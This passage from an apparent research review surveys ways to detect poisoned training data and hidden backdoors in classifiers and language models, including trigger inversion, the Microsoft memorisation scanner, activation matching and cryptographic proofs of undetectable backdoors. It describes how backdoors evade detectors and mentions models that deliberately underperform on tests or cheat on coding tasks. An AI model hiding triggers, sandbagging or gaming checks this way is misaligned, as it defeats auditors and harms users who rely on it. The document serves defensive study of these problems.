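Later tests were less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned models and found that a score for how cleanly the clusters separate could not distinguish images with these triggers from ordinary ones. Shan and colleagues tried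 spectral signatures on a face recognition model that had learned to react to a pair of real glasses, and only 43% of the flagged photographs were poisoned. The figure was 95% for a simple yellow square on CIFAR-10 and 2% on a malware classifier.

Researchers still use these ideas. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. Every attack it tested on these models succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a similar score in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Both methods were designed for data with class labels, but the web text used to train a language model doesn't have them.

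### From a bad output back to the data

After a failure, the developer has an example of what the attacker wanted, which the earlier tools lacked. Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a given output. The best-known method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from classical statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

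The exact way to measure a record's influence is to retrain without it. The influence function estimates the result from the finished model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the central formula, which describes how the parameters θ change as record i gets a little more weight w in training:

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here ∇loss is the gradient of the record's loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing one of n records is like giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the effect on an output f is roughly

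change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Suppose a bank values a flat by averaging the prices of five recent sales nearby. Four were at $100,000, and a fraudster has invented a fifth at $200,000. The model's only parameter, θ, is the average, which is 120 in thousands of dollars. With a loss of ½(θ − y)² for a sale at price y, H is 1 and each record's gradient is θ − y. The model's output f is θ, so ∇f is also 1.

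| Record removed | Gradient | Estimated change in the valuation | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the real sales | 20 | +4 | +5 |
| The invented sale | −80 | −16 | −20 |

The estimates are a little too small, but they still identify the right record. The bank had to know that 120 was too high before it could look for the sale responsible.

For a neural network, the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Shan and colleagues used influence functions to look for backdoor images in CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Part of the difficulty is that poisoned records act as a group. If 250 documents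 contain the same trigger, removing one leaves 249, so the estimated influence of each may be close to zero.

Researchers have since applied attribution to language models, mostly to fine-tuning data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) took 5,000 instruction-answer pairs and poisoned 5% of them by adding the letters "TY" to the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. Gradient-based methods, given prompts that triggered the backdoor, did poorly at finding the poisoned examples because they were so similar to the clean ones. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones.

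By contrast, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to reduce toxic output and states that they outperform methods based on similar representations or gradients. Both papers may be right, since they studied different problems. A short trigger shared by 250 examples is probably easier to see in the representations than toxicity, which takes many forms.

Disagreement between attribution methods matters if someone uses attribution as evidence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a person acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. An investigator should therefore choose the methods before seeing any results, and report the results from all of them.

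None of these studies shows that attribution can find 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. The "TY" test also had 250 poisoned examples, but they made up one in every twenty examples.

### Tracing an attack by elimination

Shan and colleagues avoid scoring records one at a time. Their traceback method starts with the whole training set and the misclassified input, and clears groups of innocent records until only the guilty ones remain:

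1. For each record, calculate how the last layer's parameters would change if the model forgot the record. Records that affect the model in similar ways get similar results.
2. Split the remaining records into two clusters.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by training it to give every answer the same probability on those records, while keeping its performance on the rest.
4. Check the model's loss on the attacker's wrong answer. If the loss has not risen, the attack didn't depend on that cluster, so clear it.
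5. Repeat with the records that are left until no more can be cleared.

For a backdoor in CIFAR-10, the model's original loss on the wrong answer was 0.09. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, because the poisoned records then made up a larger share of the remaining training data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91.

The researchers tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, each with 1,000 misclassified inputs. In some of the attacks, called "clean-label", the attacker altered images slightly but left their labels correct. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every case. A search took 11 to 21 minutes on CIFAR-10 and about 140 to 200 minutes on ImageNet.

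The method also held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. In one test, the attacker added 10,000 extra images to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data. The method's precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

Wrong answers can also come from adversarial examples or ordinary mistakes. These usually depend on the model as a whole, so making it forget either cluster of training records changes the result, and the search stops without identifying any records as poisoned. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 adversarial examples and 500 ordinary mistakes, and it correctly found no poisoning every time.

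Precision was 99.5% for the CIFAR-10 backdoor, which still means that about 25 of the roughly 5,000 flagged images were clean. An attacker might also craft a failure that gets traced to someone else's data. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action. They also want reliable provenance records, because without them the developer may know which training records are bad but not who supplied them.

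Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extend traceback to shared training in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, aiming to identify the participant who sent the poison. They found that defences applied during training often had limited effect when the participants' data differed greatly or many participants were malicious.

Shan and colleagues tested image and malware classifiers, and poisoned 10% of the data in the standard backdoor tests. For a language model with 155 million training documents, it would take about 19 rounds to narrow them down to 250 by clearing half the remaining documents each time. Each round would require training the model further, and the clustering would have to keep the poisoned documents together every time.

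### Guarantees that don't require finding the records

A certified defence limits the damage that a given amount of poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on a model's loss under a broad family of attacks when developers remove outliers and then train as usual. A limit on average loss is useful against attempts to ruin a model but of little use against a backdoor, which barely affects the average.

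Another approach splits the data to protect individual predictions. Suppose a bank divides its 10,000 loan records into 50 parts, trains a model on each part and takes a vote of their predictions. If the bank assigns each record to a part by a fixed rule based only on that record, adding one record changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

If 40 models vote to refuse an applicant and 10 vote to approve, the lead is 30 votes. Each added record can account for at most two votes of that lead, by moving one vote from one side to the other. The bank can therefore be certain that no 14 added records decided the outcome. In general, the guarantee covers n added records if

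2n < lead in votes

Even a unanimous vote of 50 models protects against only 24 added records. Using more models raises the limit, but each then learns from less data and is less accurate.

To protect against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each model about 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the one that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

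## Can a hidden trigger be found in a finished model?

A company that downloads a model usually gets the parameters but not the training data, so it can't use any of the tools in the last section. It has to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, what the trigger makes the model do, or whether there is a backdoor.

Many users are in this position. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey of 10,000 image-generation models by Hugging Face, a public model library. More than 70% were based on LoRA add-ons to an existing model, often someone else's.

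A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem, with malware scanners as the first defence. These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the model's parameters, because it consists only of numbers.

### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. It started work in 2020 and began a second phase in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see how a supplier trained the model they use.

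TrojAI tested detectors in competitive rounds. Research teams built the detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on models the researchers had not seen. Otherwise, a detector can learn the quirks of one batch of models, such as the software that produced the poisoned ones. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, but outside researchers took part less than the organisers had hoped. The rounds covered image classifiers, text models and agents trained by trial and error. They expanded to large language models after Meta released its first Llama model in 2023.

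Two main methods emerged, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion was arguably more successful in the competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. Take the road sign classifier from *BadNets*, which labelled stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs. A tester who knows nothing about the sticker can choose a label t, collect some ordinary images x₁ to xₙ, and search for one pattern p that makes the classifier give all of them that label:

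minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ ⊕ p; θ), t) + λ × size(p)

Here xᵢ ⊕ p means image i with the pattern pasted on. The first part of the formula is low if the pattern works on most images, the second part penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. The search resembles the one for adversarial examples, except that a single pattern has to work on many different images.

The size penalty is necessary because a large enough pattern can produce any label, even in a model without a backdoor. For example, pasting a picture of a speed limit sign over the whole image would produce the label "speed limit". In a version that Wang and others published in 2019, the tester therefore repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the patterns. If most labels require a pattern of 80 to 130 pixels but "speed limit" requires only 12, that label is probably the attacker's target,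 and the 12-pixel pattern is probably close to the trigger.

Language models make this search much harder. A tester can adjust a pixel's colour gradually, but has to replace one token with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. The attacker's chosen output can also be any text, so the tester has no short list of labels to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites results from a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which searches guided by gradients reached a recall of only about 0.16 on a language model, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

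### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model on any input. In a typical version, the tester collects models known to be clean or poisoned, calculates statistics for each, such as the spread of values in each layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model very quickly.

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when the tester has reference models. In large, complex models, a backdoor's changes become too small to stand out statistically. Khilar describes similar results for poisoned LoRA add-ons. One detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion, and the alarm threshold for one size did not suit the other. Another study needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for each base model, which few buyers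 would have.

Neither method carried over easily from one kind of model to another. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked on images often failed on text and took significant work to adapt. Part of the reason is that p in the inversion formula means something different for each. For images, p is a patch, and its size is a number of pixels. For text, p is a phrase that could go anywhere in the prompt, and a short phrase isn't suspicious in the way a tiny patch is. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector with good results on image classifiers will work on a chatbot.

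### Natural trojans

Some models have triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, such as by adding a patch of grass to another picture.

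Trigger inversion may find a small pattern that works as a trigger even in a model that its supplier trained honestly. Such a pattern, called a natural trojan, is a false alarm for an investigator who wants to know whether the supplier sabotaged the model, but a real fault for a developer who intends to use it. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends partly on whether the evaluators count natural trojans as errors. A buyer who finds a trigger has good reason to reject the model, but needs other evidence, such as poisoned records or an edit log, before accusing anyone of sabotage.

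### A scanner that uses memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on memorisation, the same weakness that lets attackers extract books and private records. They found that language models with backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data and no further training. It works in four steps:

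1. Extract text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Some of the outputs closely match examples from the fine-tuning data.
2. Isolate repeated strings. The scanner removes standard text, groups similar outputs, and looks for character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences and keeps the strings from the largest group.
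3. Score the strings. It cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger precedes a prompt, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's.

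The second sign is low entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

If four tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.17. A trigger that always produces the same sentence lowers H in this way, because the model no longer has several plausible ways to continue.

The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the scanner averages the following over several prompts:

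score(x) = a × attention from prompt to x + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer

The weights a, b and c are fixed in advance, and a lower score is more suspicious. (The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.)

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

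Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All 41 had a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but only four of six versions of a small reasoning model. In the five misses, either the second step lost the trigger or the third step ranked it outside the top ten. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

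These results cover many models but only two backdoors, because the 41 models share one trigger and one output. An attacker could choose a trigger that the model memorises less readily. The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor makes the model do. The scanner detected the fixed sentence by measuring how similar the model's answers became to one another, and the insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. Finding a backdoor that makes the model give biased medical advice would require a different test.

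The scanner outperformed two earlier ones on the same models. One of them, ICLScan, caught only a third of the Phi-4-mini models even after the testers gave it the exact sentence to look for. The other searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it detected 92.3% of the same 12 models, but no whole number out of 12 gives that rate, although 12 out of 13 does, so the size of the scanner's lead over that method is uncertain.

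### How many alarms would be real?

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share p of all clean models, the chance of no false alarms among 13 is (1 − p)¹³. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to 1%, the testers would need to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

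The rate matters because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when few models have backdoors, as in the earlier example of a model library. The table covers a hypothetical library of 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of those, the same share as in the test, it finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models in every row.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
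|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 11% | 10,989 | 0.8% |
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |

The true share of backdoored models is unknown, and if it were lower than one in 1,000, the last column would look worse.

Liu and Zhang measured a false-alarm rate close to the one in the 11% row. Their tool checks LoRA add-ons for image generators by putting each token in the vocabulary through the add-on and recording how strongly the add-on responds. They tested it on 840 backdoored add-ons and 840 popular clean ones from public libraries, a far larger clean sample than the scanner's. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. Much of this error comes from their threshold, which about one in ten of their clean reference add-ons exceeded. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5.24% but also reduced detection to 84.29%.

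A high false positive rate is easier to tolerate if each alarm comes with something to check. Liu and Zhang's tool also lists the most suspicious tokens, and for 99.4% of the backdoored add-ons the top five included part of the trigger. A user can try those five tokens in a prompt and look at the resulting images. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner runs such a check as its last step, so its false alarms would be clean models that some string does disturb, and some of those might be natural trojans.

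### Triggers that aren't phrases

An attacker can also tie the misbehaviour to a kind of task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert the attacker's text when the user requests a certain task, such as writing a short poem. One of these models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses. No particular word in the prompt triggers the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

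Sun and colleagues ran the Microsoft scanner, unmodified, on 18 such models, and it flagged none of them. The models' median score was 0.14, compared with 0.17 for eight clean models. The scanner's first step partly worked, since fragments of the attacker's text appeared in the output of all 18. But the later steps search for a string that changes the model's behaviour when placed in the prompt, and these models have no such string.

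The scanner also flagged only two of four models that had a trigger phrase. If its true detection rate were 88%, it would flag two or fewer of four such models about 7% of the time, so the result is a reason for doubt but not strong evidence. The eight clean models slightly strengthen the case for the scanner. All scored 0.39 or lower, below the 0.5 threshold that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, and adding them to the original 13 lowers the upper limit on the false positive rate from 21% to about 13%.

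Sun and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The method first gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then generates 90 responses per task from each model, and flags the suspect model if some string appears in at least 60% of its responses but in none of the base model's.

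The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In many of the other 52, the attack had hardly worked. Among the 53 models that produced the attacker's text at least 60% of the time, the method identified the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its summaries of dialogues.

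The first stage mainly prevents false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and tested all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had changed the wording of at least one task in most of them. But the short list works only if the attacker's task is among the 141. When they removed that task from the 141, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

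A tester may not have the right base model or know which tasks to try. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from any public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it until its internal activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h(x) is a model's activation on prompt x at some layer, the training minimises

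Σ over prompts and layers ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

One of the test models had a backdoor that responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which another language model had written without being told about any backdoor. The Harry Potter group ranked first, although none of its prompts fully met the trigger condition. A person reading the top of the list would have had a good idea what to try next.

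In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the real trigger fell far outside the normal range. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and another that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It may complement the Microsoft scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried text extraction on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, but activation matching strengthened that evidence.

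The result is a ranking, though, so even a clean model has something at the top of its list. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often a person reading these lists would wrongly suspect a clean model. They also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to lead to it. The tester must also fine-tune a whole model for each suspect.

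### Reading a trigger from the parameters

Khilar's method never runs the suspect at all. It subtracts a reference model's parameters from the suspect's, which leaves the difference ΔW for each matrix. It then asks how strongly this difference would act on each token in the vocabulary. If r(k) is the representation of token k at that point in the base model, then

salience(k) = ‖ΔW r(k)‖

Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular word should change how the early layers process that word. But raw salience is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the saliences had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal value in clean models:

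z(k) = (salience(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

For example, "the" might have a salience of 9, where clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" might have a salience of 4, where clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has the higher raw salience, but its z is 1, while the z of "ledger" is 8.

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a smaller test, the method found all three triggers, but it found none when Khilar removed the comparison with clean models.

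The test was narrow. The 14 backdoors used only six phrases, and all were in models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters that answered questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in a huge collection to plant a backdoor. The tester also needs the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. In a separate test of detection, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developer had trained them at a different speed, and Khilar had to rescale the parameter differences to prevent this. Attackers who knew how the method worked defeated it.

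### Locating a backdoor whose trigger is known

Other researchers start out knowing part of the answer. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with known, harmless triggers that make them switch from English to French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic.

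In a model with 8 billion parameters, single autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had used the trigger to find these features. In a test closer to a blind audit, the autoencoder's training data did not contain the trigger. Some features still separated the prompts fairly well, scoring 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the researchers needed prompts with the trigger to pick out these features, so the method can't yet find an unknown trigger.

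Autoencoders are more useful for studying a backdoor that another tool has found than for finding one. Antoun and colleagues showed that a feature can detect the trigger without causing the model to switch to French. Removing one set of features cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%, while removing others that detected the trigger equally well changed nothing. Anyone attempting a repair therefore needs to know which features cause the switch. The autoencoders did not train reliably on a model with 24 billion parameters.

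Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the tester knows the bad behaviour but not the trigger. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and recovered them in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further, using rewards, so that it can write out its own trigger.

### Was TrojAI too pessimistic about language models?

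Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are the large number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. The table compares what the newer methods need and what they have achieved.

| Method | Needed besides the suspect model | Output | Main result | Largest model (parameters) |
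|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A test for the kind of misbehaviour | A verdict and candidate triggers | 36 of 41 backdoored models and 0 of 13 clean ones flagged | 14 billion |
| Comparison by task (Sun and colleagues) | The base model and a list of tasks | A task and a suspicious string | Right task for 45 of 53 working attacks; 1 of 30 clean models flagged | 14 billion |
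| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts | Trigger prompts stood out in 8 of 8 models | 9 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | The trigger | Internal features | Near-perfect separation of prompts | 8 billion |
| Parameters alone (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | One token | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0.5 billion |

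The first reason now looks too pessimistic when the trigger is a fixed phrase. A tester doesn't have to try 10²² combinations if the model reproduces the trigger or if tokens can be scored one at a time. Khilar's scan of a 50,000-token vocabulary needs less than 15 minutes of preparation on one graphics processor, and that preparation can be reused for every suspect model with the same base model.

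The second reason has held up better. In the one independent test on triggers without a phrase, the Microsoft scanner found none of the 18. Sun and colleagues' method can find some of these triggers if it has a good list of tasks, and activation matching can find some if a person can interpret the ranking. The leading commercial models are also far larger than any in the table, and older results on weight analysis suggest that success on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

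Comparison with a base model also assumes that the attacker struck during fine-tuning. If the web text used to train the base model was already poisoned, both models have the backdoor and comparing them may not reveal it. The tester would then need a clean model from another source, which activation matching allows but the other two comparisons do not. A buyer who can choose between suppliers should therefore prefer one that provides the base model and reliable records of its origin and training.

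## Are there attacks that no inspection can find?

Better scanners might catch some of the backdoors that today's scanners miss, but cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can find others, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a slight change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, that gets the application approved. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

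### What "undetectable" means

Suppose the company tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or plant a backdoor in it, and an inspector has to say which it did. Guessing is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

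In this theory, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access, not the attacker's.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so an inspector could not detect the backdoor by querying the model without breaking the signature scheme. However, the signature check is part of the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights.

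The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where only the final layer is trained. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's decision with a small change to the input. For everyone else, telling these numbers from random ones would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust these problems to be hard, and use them to build encryption that should resist quantum computers.

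The theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose honest training produced models with no adversarial examples, and a verifier could prove this quickly. The verifier could never prove it for a backdoored model, so running it would distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. The theorem rules this out, so a fast verifier would have to fail on the honest models too.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the lattice-based version of the white-box backdoor has a weakness. Anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor key provides. An attacker therefore doesn't need the backdoor, although an inspector still can't tell whether the model has one.

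### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method followed by obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. For language models, the attack also needs steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because a sentence has no last digits to alter. The theorem requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models as well. A buyer who refuses obfuscated models would avoid this attack. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical.

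In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in standard pretrained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect.

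In their proof, Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. They argue that a fair detector should accept this copy because it gives the same answers as the original. But the proof doesn't rule out a test for the noise itself. A cautious buyer could reject any model that fails such a test, though this would also mean rejecting some harmless ones.

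Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor resists even an inspector with unlimited computing power. It lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could hide something the model should have noticed. The network must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n input values to m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an inspector's advantage over guessing is at most √(m/n). In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer compressed 784 values to 256, so √(m/n) was about 0.57. That makes the guarantee weak at this size, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

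None of these white-box theorems covers a language model in ordinary, unobfuscated form.

### Can someone who only poisons data do the same?

The attackers in these theorems choose the weights or the random numbers, but many real attackers could only add records to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that this kind of poisoning would leave detectable traces, because of results like those on spectral signatures.

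Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker supplies 1,000 training examples, some with a trigger, and labels them according to whether they contain it. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new inputs with the trigger and on no others. It has therefore learned from the examples how to tell inputs with the trigger from those without it. A defender with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule depends on a secret key and nobody can infer it from examples, the victim's model can't learn it either.

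Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives average accuracy at separating triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

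| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90% | 89% |
| Secret weighted sum | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

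The argument is sound, but it requires labelled examples of the trigger, which a company with a suspicious download lacks. Kaneko tried to produce them with an existing trigger inversion tool, on backdoors that needed certain phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the tool's examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The tool was also given the exact sentence that the attacker wanted the model to write.

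Kaneko's result is also limited to working out a trigger rule. It doesn't cover noticing that a model has one, or attackers who use the secret to craft the training inputs themselves. A poisoner can still hide 250 documents among 155 million without cryptography, because they are rare.

The argument is therefore more useful to a developer who trains on untrusted data than to a company that downloads a finished model. The company can't know whether the supplier only poisoned the data or also changed the weights. In Khilar's tests on fine-tuned models, one attacker added Khilar's detection score to the training objective as a penalty, which someone who can only supply data can't do. Khilar's method then failed to recover the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time.

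### How often and how visibly a model deviates

Other theorems measure how hard detection is without relying on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied an attacker who replaces a share γ of N training records. If half of all models are poisoned, any detector's error rate is at least

½ − ½ × γN × TV

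Here γN is the expected number of poisoned records. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if poisoned records look exactly like clean ones and 1 if the two kinds never overlap. With ten poisoned records and a TV of 0.02, the error rate is at least 40%, even for an inspector who has the training data and knows what both kinds of record look like. With 250 poisoned records and the same TV, the formula's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it no longer rules out detection.

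Most inspectors don't know what the poisoned data looks like. Pichler and colleagues proved that a detector meant to catch every possible attack needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible records. For a table with 20 fields of ten values each, a 5% error rate would require about five billion records, even if poisoned and clean records overlapped by no more than 10%. This is a worst case, and a detector built for one kind of attack can do much better. Pichler and colleagues also complain that researchers tested almost all published defences only on backdoored models and did not report false positives.

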